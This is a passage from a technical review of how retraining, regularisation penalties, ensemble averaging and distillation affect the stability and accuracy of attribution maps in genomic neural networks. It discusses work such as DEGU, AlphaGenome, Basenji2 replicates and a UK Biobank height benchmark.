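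This formula gives a similarity between −1 and 1, but Tseng and colleagues report values from about 30 to 406. Their values must therefore be on a different scale, perhaps one that adds up a ratio for each position. Higher still means closer agreement, and the two figures for the same dataset and kind of network can be compared. But we can't tell from a value of 95.6 how far two maps are from being identical.

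### Agreement rose much more than accuracy

The table gives average similarities on held-out peak sequences. The first pair of columns compares networks trained from different random starts. The second pair compares networks trained on all the data with networks trained on 1% of it.

| Network | Different starts, no penalty | Different starts, penalty | All data vs 1%, no penalty | All data vs 1%, penalty |
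|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, SPI1 | 95.6 | 134.3 | 29.8 | 42.0 |
| Binary, GATA2 | 105.8 | 140.5 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| Binary, Nanog/Oct4/Sox2 | 107.0 | 129.0 | 43.1 | 53.1 |
| Binary, K562 | 121.1 | 197.5 | 48.3 | 67.2 |
| Profile, SPI1 | 332.9 | 405.6 | 77.6 | 233.1 |
| Profile, GATA2 | 369.1 | 390.5 | 102.9 | 121.6 |
| Profile, Nanog/Oct4/Sox2 | 216.7 | 246.5 | 66.9 | 109.7 |
| Profile, K562 | 210.2 | 236.0 | 31.4 | 121.3 |

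The penalty raised agreement across random starts by 21 to 63% for binary networks and by 6 to 22% for profile networks. The smaller gains make sense if profile networks overfit less without the penalty.

The accuracy of the binary networks barely changed. It rose from 87.996% to 88.347% for SPI1 and from 90.049% to 90.362% for K562, while agreement between runs rose by 40% and 63%, respectively. The largest gain in accuracy on any dataset was 0.8 percentage points. These accuracy figures are for the best of the 30 runs in each condition, so a typical run may have gained more or less. Even so, test accuracy alone would have given little reason to suspect that the maps had changed so much.

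A network trained on only 1% of the data has far fewer examples for telling motifs from noise. The penalty brought the maps of these networks closer to those of networks trained on all the data. The effect was largest for two profile networks, where agreement tripled for SPI1 and nearly quadrupled for K562. Tseng and colleagues describe these improvements as even stronger than those across random starts. In relative terms, this is true for seven of the eight rows, though only barely for binary SPI1. The exception is binary K562, where agreement rose by 39%, compared with 63% across random starts.

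The penalty does not make up for the missing data. For binary SPI1, the similarity between networks trained on the full data and networks trained on 1% of it reached 42.0 with the penalty, compared with 95.6 between two full-data networks trained without it.

### Better maps or only smoother ones?

A network rewarded for maps that look like motifs will produce them whether or not it has learned the right motifs. Several of the reported improvements do little to show that the penalised networks learned the right ones. Their maps had less high-frequency variation and lower entropy, meaning that the attribution was concentrated on fewer letters. But the penalty directly discourages high-frequency variation, and flattening the noise between motifs would also lower the entropy.

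Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because smoothing alone can raise it. Suppose one network's attribution falls entirely on the second of four letters and another's falls entirely on the third. Their maps are (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 0), with a continuous Jaccard similarity of 0. Spreading each spike over its neighbours gives (1, 2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2, 1). The similarity rises to 1/3, although the maps still peak at different letters. A useful control would be to smooth the maps of the unpenalised networks after training and compare them again.

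A network could also satisfy the penalty without changing its predictions for real DNA. Training could in principle tidy the gradients by adding a term like the earlier c(A + C + G + T − 1), which is always zero for real DNA. DeepSHAP gives some protection against this because it compares a real sequence with shuffled ones, which are all valid DNA. When one letter replaces another, a term with constant c gains c from the new letter and loses c from the old one, so it contributes nothing once the four channels are added together. The penalised networks also had better DeepSHAP maps, so this trick alone cannot explain the improvement.

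Stronger evidence comes from sequences or measurements that show where the motifs are. Tseng and colleagues generated synthetic sequences with SPI1 motifs in known places and trained simple binary networks on them. The penalty raised the average share of attribution that fell inside the motifs from 22% to 66%. Smoothing alone would not move this much attribution to the right places. However, the task was easy and used planted motifs.

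For real DNA, they used ChIP-nexus, a more precise relative of ChIP-seq. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* explains that ChIP-nexus uses an exonuclease, an enzyme that digests DNA from the end, to produce narrow, sharp footprints of the bound protein. The method's resolution is about 10 letters. Because the networks had been trained on ChIP-seq, the ChIP-nexus data provided a separate laboratory check on the maps.

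In the profile networks for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2, the share of attribution inside ChIP-nexus peaks rose from 0.689 to 0.787. In the binary networks it rose only from 0.806 to 0.830. For K562, the share inside footprints that others had extracted from DNase-seq data rose from 0.236 to 0.298 in the profile networks and from 0.272 to 0.281 in the binary ones. The K562 check is less independent because those networks were also trained on DNase-seq data.

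### The missing Nanog motifs

Nanog is a hard case because it often binds near Oct4 and Sox2. *A Biophysical Model for Analysis of Transcription Factor Interaction* reports that the motifs earlier researchers had extracted from ChIP-seq data for the three factors looked remarkably similar, and suggests that the factors' shared locations were the cause. A search limited to sequences bound by only one of the three factors yielded a different motif for Nanog. The invented example with motifs A and B called for the same kind of search.

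Tseng and colleagues ran TF-MoDISco on the Nanog predictions of their profile networks. It found two known Nanog motifs, ATCAA and GGAAAT, and the joint Oct4-Sox2 motif in the network trained with the penalty, but missed both Nanog motifs in the one trained without it. The researchers then scanned test sequences for the motifs from each network and ranked the matches by attribution. Matches from the penalised network coincided with bound sites in the ChIP-nexus data considerably more often than those from the unpenalised network.

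A network may use a motif that TF-MoDISco misses. By default, the program disbands clusters with fewer than 30 snippets, so it could drop a motif with noisy attributions. The clustering is also partly random, so the program repeats it many times from different seeds to stabilize the result. The missing motifs show that the penalty helped a biologist find Nanog's motifs, but the network may have used those motifs even without the penalty.

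The two motifs also came from earlier work, with contributions from Shrikumar and Kundaje, that interpreted a network trained on ChIP-nexus data. The list of correct answers therefore depended partly on the same family of methods. The overlap with ChIP-nexus peaks avoids this problem because it compares the maps with where the protein was in the cell.

### Where the binary networks did worse

The researchers also ranked the letters of each sequence by attribution and used the area under a precision-recall curve to measure how well the ranking picked out letters inside peaks or footprints. This score improved on every dataset for the profile networks. For SPI1, for example, it rose from 0.398 to 0.470 on ChIP-seq peaks.

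Two scores fell in the binary networks. The score on ChIP-seq peaks for Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 went from 0.674 to 0.669, and the score on footprints for K562 went from 0.235 to 0.229.

Tseng and colleagues blame the binary labels, not the penalty. Other proteins bound outside the peak can help a factor bind, and their motifs help a network predict the correct label. If the penalty brings out every useful motif, it will also bring out these secondary ones, which the score will count as errors. In the highlighted regions outside ChIP-nexus peaks and K562 footprints, the researchers found motifs of important secondary factors.

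Later work makes this plausible for Nanog. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* reports that Nanog binding depends strongly on other motifs, including the Oct4-Sox2 motif. Both declines are also very small. But the explanation makes it harder to find evidence against the penalty with this test, because attribution inside a peak counts in the penalty's favour and attribution outside it may fall on a secondary motif. Changing the secondary motifs in the laboratory and remeasuring binding would show which of them affect it.

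### What the penalty cannot correct

ChIP-nexus shows whether a map points to real binding sites, but not whether the map is faithful to the network. A map could highlight all the right sites even if the network relied partly on something else.

The share of G and C in the surrounding DNA is one such alternative. Tseng and colleagues simulated training data in which the positive sequences had up to 4 percentage points more G and C than the negative ones. Judging by the attributions in the background, unpenalised networks relied on this difference more as it grew. The penalty limited this reliance and left the importance of motifs rich in G and C intact. This is useful to a biologist looking for motifs, but the letter composition did help to predict the label in these data. The penalty therefore steered attribution away from a useful clue because it did not look like a motif. The same preference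 could hide a cell's response to some broad property of its DNA.

The penalty also cannot distinguish between two motifs that always occur together. Models 1 and 2 in the invented example both have smooth, motif-like maps, so both receive only a small penalty. Thirty penalised runs could still split between motif A and motif B, or all rely on the one that the cell does not use.

### Other penalties

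The unpenalised networks had no other regularisation, so any restraint on overfitting might have improved the maps. To test this, the researchers trained binary SPI1 networks with L2 regularisation, a standard method that penalises large weights. It improved the predictions more than the Fourier penalty did, but produced the worst maps of the three. The precision-recall score on peaks was 0.585 with L2, 0.595 with no regularisation and 0.616 with the Fourier penalty.

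They also tried two priors from Erion and colleagues. The smoothness prior penalises every difference in attribution between neighbouring letters, including those at the edges of real motifs. The sparsity prior falls as attribution concentrates on fewer letters and is lowest when a single letter receives all of it. With weights chosen the same way as for the Fourier penalty, models trained with these priors scored 0.616 and 0.619 on peaks. Their maps were just as good by this measure, but their predictions were significantly worse.

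After the researchers tuned the weights of the two priors for the lowest prediction loss on validation data, the predictions mostly recovered, but the scores on peaks fell to 0.601 and 0.597. Some loss of map quality was to be expected, because tuning for prediction alone favours a weak penalty. Without such tuning, the Fourier penalty gave a lower prediction loss than either tuned prior and kept its score of 0.616.

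Researchers still use DeepSHAP and TF-MoDISco to study the same biology. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, for instance, uses them to examine Oct4, Sox2 and Nanog again. Tseng later tried to do without attribution maps. In *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) still call importance scores potentially "unstable and unreliable", and they present ARGMINN, a network they designed so that each first-layer filter has to represent one motif. A training penalty discourages two filters from responding to the same stretch of DNA, and the later layers work directly from the filters' responses, so biologists can read the motifs from the weights.

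On simulated and real data, ARGMINN generally missed fewer relevant motifs than the other methods and produced fewer duplicates. TF-MoDISco, working from DeepSHAP maps, recovered many relevant motifs but also produced many duplicates and patterns that matched no relevant motif. ARGMINN's motifs can be read directly from its weights, which removes the uncertainty of a separate attribution method, but a new training run could still learn a different set of motifs. For ordinary networks, *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* recommends computing attribution scores from several training runs, where computing resources allow, and checking how much they vary.

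## Averaging ten models, and training one model to imitate the average

Tseng and colleagues changed the training of each network so that separate runs would give more similar maps. A simpler remedy is to keep the training method unchanged, train the same network several times from different seeds, and average the attribution maps. Averaging also works on photographs. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the gradients of image classifiers fluctuated considerably with the randomness of training, and that DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad could also give qualitatively different maps. Averaging over networks removed the noisy artefacts, and they concluded that attributions from one network are "at least incomplete".

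### What an average map describes

For gradients, the average map has an exact meaning. Let f₁ to f_M be the M networks and let F be the average of their predictions. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial f_m}{\partial x_i}$$

The average of the saliency maps is therefore the saliency map of the averaged prediction. The same is true of Shapley values and integrated gradients, provided every network has the same baseline. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is because these methods are linear in the model. It is also true of in silico mutagenesis, which only subtracts one prediction from another. The two maps no longer match if a researcher takes absolute values, or turns each map into a ranking, before averaging.

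The earlier example of a smooth function with a tiny, fast wiggle shows why the average map is usually cleaner. Suppose ten networks have the same smooth part, but each has its own wiggle, shifted at random. Averaging them partly cancels the slopes of the wiggles, reducing their typical size by a factor of √10, or about three, and leaves the slope of the smooth part unchanged.

### How much noise remains

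Real networks don't make independent errors. Take one position in the map and treat each network's value there as the correct value plus an error with variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two networks. The variance of the average comes from adding M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, then dividing by M²:

$$\frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

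With ten networks and ρ = 0.2, this is σ²(0.2 + 0.08) = 0.28σ². The typical error, which is the square root, falls to about 53% of a single network's. Further networks add little:

| Number of networks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the average, as a multiple of σ² (ρ = 0.2) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.232 | 0.208 | 0.2 |

Averaging does not reduce the term ρσ², which represents errors the networks share. These errors can come from a bias in the measurements or a difference in letter composition between the two classes of training sequence.

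Comparing the networks cannot reveal this shared part of the error, because it cancels when one map is subtracted from another. In the example, estimating one network's error variance from the spread between the ten maps would give 0.8σ². Dividing by ten would then give 0.08σ² for the average, but the true figure is 0.28σ².

### DEGU: ten teachers and one student

An ensemble of ten networks has to make ten predictions for every sequence, which is expensive across a whole genome. Distillation reduces this to one. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation* (2026), call their version DEGU, and it has three steps:

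1. Train ten "teacher" networks of the same design from different random starting weights.
2. Run all ten on each training sequence, and compute the mean and standard deviation of their predictions.
3. Train a new "student" network to predict both numbers. Its loss is the squared error on the mean plus the squared error on the standard deviation, with equal weight.

The student has the same design as its teachers apart from the extra outputs. It learns from the teachers' predictions instead of the laboratory measurements. If the laboratory repeated the experiment at least three times, the student can also learn to predict how much the measurements vary.

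Zhou and colleagues tested DEGU on three kinds of data. Two came from reporter assays, which measure how strongly a piece of DNA switches on a test gene. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that raise gene activity, and promoters are stretches where copying of a gene begins.

| Task | Input | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fly enhancers (STARR-seq) | 249 letters | Activity with a developmental and a housekeeping promoter |
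| Human reporter assay (lentiMPRA) | 230 letters | Activity in K562 or HepG2 cells |
| Chromatin accessibility (ATAC-seq) | 2,048 letters | The signal along the sequence in A549 cells |

On the two reporter assays, the students predicted better than networks with ordinary training and came close to the full ensemble. The result was clearest for fly enhancers, where students trained on a random quarter of the data, about 100,000 sequences, were about as accurate as ordinary networks trained on all 402,296. This saves laboratory work but not training time, because training a student requires training ten teachers first. In the human assay, the gains were larger for K562 than for HepG2. On ATAC-seq, the students did about as well as ordinary networks and slightly worse than the ensemble.

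A student can outperform an ordinary network of the same design, probably because its targets contain less noise. Each measurement includes experimental noise, and averaging ten models' predictions removes much of it.

The researchers also trained 15 more fly networks to vary the number of teachers. The ensemble's accuracy levelled off at around ten networks, and the students' accuracy at around five teachers.

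### Learning from mutated sequences

Teachers can also label sequences that no one has measured. *EvoAug* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method from the same laboratory, had no such labels. It expanded the training data by randomly mutating letters, deleting, inserting or moving segments, or adding noise, and each altered sequence kept the label of the original.

That label is sometimes wrong, because a mutation can destroy a motif. Each type of alteration also builds in an assumption. Random insertions, for example, train the network to ignore the distance between motifs. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the networks a second time on the unaltered data. When they tested predictions against laboratory measurements of single-letter changes, networks trained only on randomly mutated or noisy sequences did poorly, since their training had treated small changes as harmless.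 After the second stage, these networks did better than networks with ordinary training.

EvoAug improved accuracy on all three types of data that Lee and colleagues tried. More of Basset's first-layer filters matched known motifs, and the attribution maps for fly enhancers had clearer motifs and less noise.

In DEGU, the teachers predict a new label for each mutated sequence, so the method does not assume that the original label still holds. Students trained this way were slightly but consistently more accurate on the original test set. On mutated and shuffled sequences, their predictions were also closer to those of a reference ensemble of ten EvoAug-trained networks. No laboratory had measured those sequences, so this second result shows only that the students imitated the reference ensemble better, and the ensemble could be wrong. Training the teachers with EvoAug improved both the ensemble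 and its students. But if all ten teachers have learned to ignore the distance between motifs, averaging their predictions will not remove that bias.

### Two tests of the students' maps

Zhou and colleagues compared attribution maps for the 1,000 test sequences with the highest measured activity. They used DeepSHAP for the fly networks and saliency for the human ones, and applied the gradient correction of Majdandzic and colleagues to every map. For each task, they had ten ordinary networks, which were also the teachers, and ten students trained from different seeds.

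They first averaged the maps of the ten ordinary networks and measured how far each map was from this average. On all the tasks, the students' maps were closer to it than the ordinary networks' maps were. The comparison favoured the ordinary networks, because each of their maps made up a tenth of the average. With ρ = 0.2 as before, the squared distance from the average would be 0.72σ² for a network inside the ensemble and 0.88σ² for an eleventh network trained in the ordinary way.

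The result also does not follow automatically from the training, because students learn to match predictions, and two networks with the same predictions can have very different gradients. The students still imitated the ensemble's gradients, which were not part of the training loss.

For the second test, the researchers measured how much the maps varied from seed to seed at each letter and position. Maps from the ten students varied significantly less than maps from the ten ordinary networks. Part of that difference could have come from scale, since maps with the same pattern but different overall sizes would count as inconsistent. When the researchers divided each map by its largest absolute value, the students' maps were still more consistent.

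In work on AlphaGenome, the network that takes a million letters of DNA, Avsec and colleagues found that distilling even a single teacher improved some predictions of the effects of genetic variants. Some of the benefit of distillation can therefore come from learning from a network's smooth outputs, without any averaging. A useful control here would be to test whether students of one teacher also have more consistent maps. If they did, averaging would explain less of the improvement.

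### Does the average reflect the biology?

Being close to the ensemble's map is good only if that map is right. Zhou and colleagues state that they assume the averaged maps "best reflect the underlying biology". In an earlier conference poster, *Predicting model uncertainty in genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, Zhou and Koo called the ensemble's map the "ground truth", with the quotation marks in the original.

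The assumption is reasonable for noise that differs between runs, but it does not cover errors that the networks share. A laboratory could test it by measuring the effect of every single-letter change in a set of sequences, then checking whether the average map matches these measurements better than the ten individual maps do. The most informative positions would be those where most of the networks agree and one differs.

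DEGU has passed a partial check of this kind, in which Zhou and colleagues used existing measurements of the effects of single-letter changes in four human regulatory elements. The students' predictions of these effects generally correlated better with the measurements than ordinary networks' predictions did, especially if the students had also trained on mutated sequences. An in silico mutagenesis map consists of such predictions, so this result is direct evidence for that type of map. It is less direct evidence for the DeepSHAP and saliency maps in the two tests.

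Known motifs offer an easier check, but a random map also hits some motifs by chance. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) shows that scores need correcting for this before they are compared between factors. It also shows that three seeds can be too few to judge stability. For the factor GATA1, the scores from three seeds lay within 0.009 of each other, which made it look like the most stable factor. Two further seeds then scored 0.17 lower, although the AUC on validation data changed by no more than 0.004.

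### Why students of the same teachers agree

All ten students in the second test learned from the same ten teachers. The experiment varied the students' seeds but not the teachers'. If the teachers' average predictions depend on a false motif, the students can agree on that motif because they all learned it from the same teachers.

By the variance formula, a perfect student would have all of the ensemble's error, 0.28σ² in the example. Ten perfect students would have identical maps, all with that same error. The 0.08σ² that averaging left over is specific to those ten teachers, and a new set of teachers would make a different error. The other 0.2σ² would reappear with any teachers trained on the same data.

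A better test would be to train two separate sets of teachers and compare the students of one set with those of the other. The 25 fly networks that Zhou and colleagues trained would be enough for two ensembles of ten. Even if the students agreed, both sets of teachers could share the same errors. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), an analysis of how models select informative genes, likewise treats convergence on similar content by two different classes of model as agreement between the models, not as evidence that the selection is biologically correct.

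Zhou and colleagues' results show how far agreement between models can understate error. Their student models predicted the spread of the teachers' predictions well, but 95% intervals built from this spread alone contained the measured value far less than 95% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from measurement noise, which the teachers' spread doesn't include. The researchers could correct the intervals by rescaling them with held-out measurements, a procedure called conformal prediction, but attribution maps usually have no measured value to rescale against.

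### An average that describes none of its members

In the invented example with motifs A and B, suppose five of ten networks rely only on A and the other five only on B. Their average is Model 3 from that example, with the map (0.5, 0.5), although none of the ten networks uses both motifs.

The average at least treats the motifs equally, which is a fair summary of data that cannot distinguish them. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such interchangeable features can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and always rank one feature above another. A ranking from one model can flip in up to half of all retrainings. An average over many models gives a tie, so it does not rank one feature above another.

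However, if each run is equally likely to settle on A or B, only about a quarter of ten-network ensembles will split five to five, and the rest will seem to favour one motif. If training finds A more easily, even a very large ensemble will favour A, whatever the cell does.

Laberge and colleagues saw something similar with five small networks trained on an artificial function in which two features mattered equally. The average attributions were 4.65 and 3.90, which wrongly suggested that one feature was more important. One network, with the second-lowest test error of the five, ranked them in the opposite order. Laberge and colleagues propose keeping only the statements on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. Here, all five networks ranked both features above the remaining two. Dropping the order of the top two loses less information than it seems to, because that order was never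 reliable.

A student could completely hide the teachers' disagreement over A and B. All ten teachers make the same predictions on the training sequences, so the student has no sign that they differ and may rely on A, on B or on both. Training on mutated sequences would help. When a mutation destroys B, five teachers output 1 and five output 0, so the student would learn a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its uncertainty output would then show the disagreement, which the average map hides.

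### Five replicates of Basenji2

Larger genomic networks also disagree most about altered sequences. In *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models* (2024), Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues trained five copies of Basenji2, which takes 131,072 letters of DNA and predicts 5,313 sets of measurements. The copies differed only in random seed and had similar test accuracy. On held-out stretches of the reference genome, the predictions of two copies had a median correlation above 0.9 for every type of measurement.

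Their saliency maps also tended to mark the same regions as important for gene activity, but the researchers summed the absolute gradients in 128-letter windows before comparing the maps. Each window can hold several motifs, so two copies could give a window similar scores while relying on different motifs inside it.

The copies agreed much less about genetic variants known to affect gene activity. Bajwa and colleagues asked each copy whether a variant raises or lowers the activity of its gene:

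| Five copies of Basenji2 | Share of variants |
|---|---|
| Disagreed about the direction | 55% |
| All agreed and were right | 29% |
| All agreed and were wrong | 16% |

When all five copies agreed, they were right only about 65% of the time. A majority vote cannot correct the 16% of variants that all five got wrong. It also helped little with the other variants, and for the predictions of gene activity in the table it was only slightly better than a single copy, in 10 of 13 tissues. The copies tended to disagree about variants with small predicted effects, and if each copy is close to guessing about these, so is a vote among five.

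The researchers then used the genomes of 421 people to predict differences in gene activity between individuals. For 67% of 3,259 genes, predictions from some copies correlated positively with the measurements, while predictions from others correlated negatively. As before, averaging the copies did not substantially improve the results. The copies' predictions also varied more for the effect of a mutation within a motif than for the effect of inserting the intact motif. That inconsistency would carry over to in silico mutagenesis maps.

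### Distillation in current genomic models

Developers of the newest large models have adopted distillation, partly because of DEGU, which Avsec and colleagues cite for the method they used to build AlphaGenome. They trained a group of teachers on the whole reference genome, then trained one student to reproduce the teachers' outputs on randomly mutated sequences. Students of 64 teachers matched and sometimes beat an ensemble of four ordinary networks. Without the mutations, the student's score for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene activity dropped by 0.06. The student needs less than a second per variant on one graphics processor.

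AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, uses the same method, with eight teachers trained from different random starts. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that the student learns the average of the teachers' predictions on randomly mutated sequences. Unlike a DEGU student, it does not learn how much those predictions vary at this stage. Avsec and colleagues had listed estimates of the model's certainty among future improvements.

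Biologists who use one of these students get the benefit of many training runs while running only one model. Because they all use the same weights, two laboratories that compute the same attribution map from AlphaGenome will get the same result. To learn whether that result would survive retraining, they would need the individual teachers or a second student trained to imitate new teachers.

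## Separating the effect of retraining from the effect of the attribution method

If a biologist retrains a network, switches to another attribution method and gets a different map, either change could be responsible. Most papers offer no way to tell which, because they use only one interpretation method. Zhou and colleagues (not the team that developed DEGU) put the share at 86% in the survey of genomics papers mentioned earlier. A language model extracted the survey data, and one of the researchers, checking 100 papers by hand, agreed with it 98% of the time.

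### Predicting height from half a million variants

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, varied both the network and the attribution method. They used data on about 300,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database, and trained the networks to predict height after adjusting for age and sex. The input is a list of more than 500,000 genetic variants rather than a DNA sequence. These variants are places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, and each is coded as 0, 1 or 2 copies of the rarer letter.

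They compared saliency with three methods that need a baseline: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the baseline and the input. The baseline was an imaginary person with the most common genotype at every variant. For each variant, they averaged the absolute attributions over about 33,000 people kept out of training.

They ran every method with and without SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the input:

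$$\hat A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Here A is any attribution method and each ε is a fresh draw of noise. In the earlier example of a smooth function with a tiny, fast wiggle, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 cuts the wiggle's average slope to about 1% of its original value and barely affects the smooth part. Unlike ensemble averaging, SmoothGrad uses only one network, so it cannot remove a false pattern that the network has learned firmly.

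### Planted variants and null variants

Nobody knows every variant that affects height, so Reynolds and Pan planted 400 artificial ones. They left the heights alone and invented genotypes to match them. With y as a person's standardised height and e as random noise, they computed

$$z = \rho y + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$$

and divided the range of z into three parts to get genotypes 0, 1 and 2 in realistic proportions. They set ρ between 0.018 and 0.070, so each planted variant accounts for at most about 0.5% of the variation in height.

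They adapted this recipe to produce 100 variants each of additive, dominant, recessive and epistatic kinds. Each copy of an additive variant has the same effect. A dominant variant has its full effect with one copy, while a recessive variant needs two. The epistatic variants came in 50 pairs, and only the combination of both variants in a pair predicts height. Recall is the share of planted variants that rank in the top 1% of all variants by attribution.

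For precision, they trained another network on the real variants plus an equal number of null variants. To make a null variant, they shuffled a real variant's genotypes between people, which preserves its frequency but breaks its link with height. They assumed that as many real variants as null ones reach the top by accident, which gives

$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{null variants in the top 1\%}}{\text{real variants in the top 1\%}}$$

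The top 1% contained 11,703 variants. The reported precision implies that about 900 of these were null for saliency and about 2,200 for integrated gradients. This precision is probably too high. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so a real variant with no effect of its own can still predict height if its neighbour affects height. The shuffled variants have no such neighbours, and the formula counts the real variants that have no effect of their own as successes.

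To measure stability, Reynolds and Pan trained ten more networks with different starting weights and data order. The relative standard deviation of a variant is the standard deviation of its ten scores divided by their mean. A variant with a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 has a relative standard deviation of 0.4. Lower values mean the scores are more stable.

In each cell below, the first number is for the plain method and the second is with SmoothGrad.

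| Method | Recall, top 1% | Precision, top 1% | Median relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.585 / 0.588 | 0.916 / 0.917 | 0.383 / 0.413 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.403 / 0.610 | 0.768 / 0.849 | 0.451 / 0.426 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.400 / 0.610 | 0.768 / 0.851 | 0.456 / 0.426 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.400 / 0.610 | 0.768 / 0.849 | 0.457 / 0.430 |

### Was the most stable method also the most accurate?

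Plain saliency was the most stable method, and the most accurate of the four plain methods. With SmoothGrad, the baseline methods had higher recall than saliency, finding 244 of the 400 planted variants compared with saliency's 234, but their precision was still lower. SmoothGrad made saliency slightly less stable and barely changed its accuracy.

The eight combinations in the table provide less evidence than eight independent comparisons would. The three baseline methods gave nearly identical results, and Gradient SHAP with a single baseline is essentially a random estimate of integrated gradients. Any evidence of a link between stability and accuracy therefore comes from little more than a comparison of two kinds of score.

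The two kinds of score also measure different things. Saliency can give a variant some attribution in people who have the most common genotype, but the baseline methods always give it none. Only 10 to 14% of people carried any given planted dominant variant, so everyone else added nothing to its baseline score. This may be why plain saliency found 99 of the 100 dominant variants and the plain baseline methods found only 39 or 40.

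If so, SmoothGrad may have helped the baseline methods partly by accident, because the added noise gives everyone some difference from the baseline. Reynolds and Pan credit the noise averaging with suppressing spurious attributions. Using a baseline chosen at random from the population would help decide between these explanations, since it would also give more people a nonzero difference.

All the methods found every additive variant, but the other kinds were harder to find. Plain saliency found 15 of the recessive variants, the smoothed baseline methods found 24, and the plain baseline methods found one, which is what chance would give. Every method found about 20 of the epistatic variants. A standard test that examines one variant at a time found 83 of the dominant variants but none of the recessive or epistatic ones. If every method misses a planted variant, the network may never have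 learned to use it, in which case omitting it is correct.

Recall and precision each come from a single network, so the gap of ten variants might disappear after retraining. Reynolds and Pan also do not report how accurate the ten networks in the stability test were, so the test may not have compared equally accurate networks.

The stability figures mostly describe variants that don't matter. Even among the top 20% of variants by saliency, precision was only 0.36, so the median variant probably has no detectable link with height. The important variants could be much more stable than the median, or less stable. Taking absolute values also hides changes of sign, so a variant that raises the predicted height in one network and lowers it in another can still look perfectly stable.

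In Reynolds and Pan's results, changing the depth of the network affected stability at least as much as changing the attribution method. With two hidden layers, the median relative standard deviation was about 0.29 for plain saliency and 0.34 for the baseline methods. With four layers, it was about 0.36 and 0.44. These numbers don't clearly support their conclusion that stability depends more on the method than on the depth. One of their supplementary tables lists saliency as the most variable method, apparently because its figures are not divided by the mean.

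The order of the methods may not hold for other data either. In one set of experiments in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), the median standard deviation of a gene's percentile rank across training seeds was 9 to 11 points for integrated gradients and 12 to 16 for DeepSHAP. If the rankings were unrelated across seeds, it would be about 28. For height, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were equally stable.

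### Sixty samples and thousands of molecules

*Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* uses far less data. One of its two datasets has 60 samples of human lung cells, half of them infected with influenza, with measurements of 4,896 proteins, 491 lipids and 138 smaller molecules called metabolites. A separate small network processes each type of measurement, and a final part combines the results to predict whether the cells were infected.

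Each setting had ten training runs, which differed in their starting weights and in dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. DeepSHAP ranked the molecules in each run. Even the eight metabolites with the best average ranks moved between the top 1% and the middle of the ranking. Other metabolites ranked near the bottom in most runs but occasionally came near the top, so a biologist with only one run could easily pick one of these for a laboratory experiment.

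With so few samples, many different sets of molecules can separate infected cells from uninfected ones, as motif A or motif B would in the invented example. The researchers also gave a simpler classifier only the top tenth of the molecules in a network's ranking, and it still performed about as well on the harder dataset, which has several virus strains. A list of molecules can therefore predict well but still change after retraining.

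To study architecture, the researchers varied the layer sizes and added up to 4,000 meaningless inputs to the metabolite data. Architecture affected the rankings, but not in a predictable direction. When the protein network started with layers of 128 units, rankings held up better if the researchers adjusted the layer sizes to the number of inputs, but when it started with 512 units, rankings held up better if they kept the sizes fixed.

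The study does not report what share of the variation came from the seed and what share from the architecture. Its ten runs per setting would allow an estimate, because the variance of a molecule's rank is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within an architecture} + \text{variance of the architectures' averages}$$

Suppose a molecule ranks 10th and 30th in two runs of one architecture, and 50th and 70th in two runs of another. The variance within each architecture is 100. The average ranks are 20 and 60, and the variance between them is 400, so architecture accounts for 80% of the total variance of 500.

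Such a calculation should leave out the less accurate networks. In the smaller setup with adjusted layers, performance on test data fell as the researchers added meaningless inputs, so the rankings may have changed partly because some networks had learned less.

The seed's share could be divided further, since a seed fixes several random choices. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which is not about genomics, reports that changing only the starting weights often produced models with nearly equal accuracy but markedly different attributions.

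### Five methods on the same trained networks

Zhou and colleagues kept each trained network fixed and changed only the attribution method, so retraining can't explain any of the disagreement they found. They took three genomic foundation models already trained on large amounts of DNA (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) and trained them further to predict the binding of five transcription factors. CTCF and MAX were meant as easy cases, GATA1 has a short motif, and SP1 and TBP bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters.

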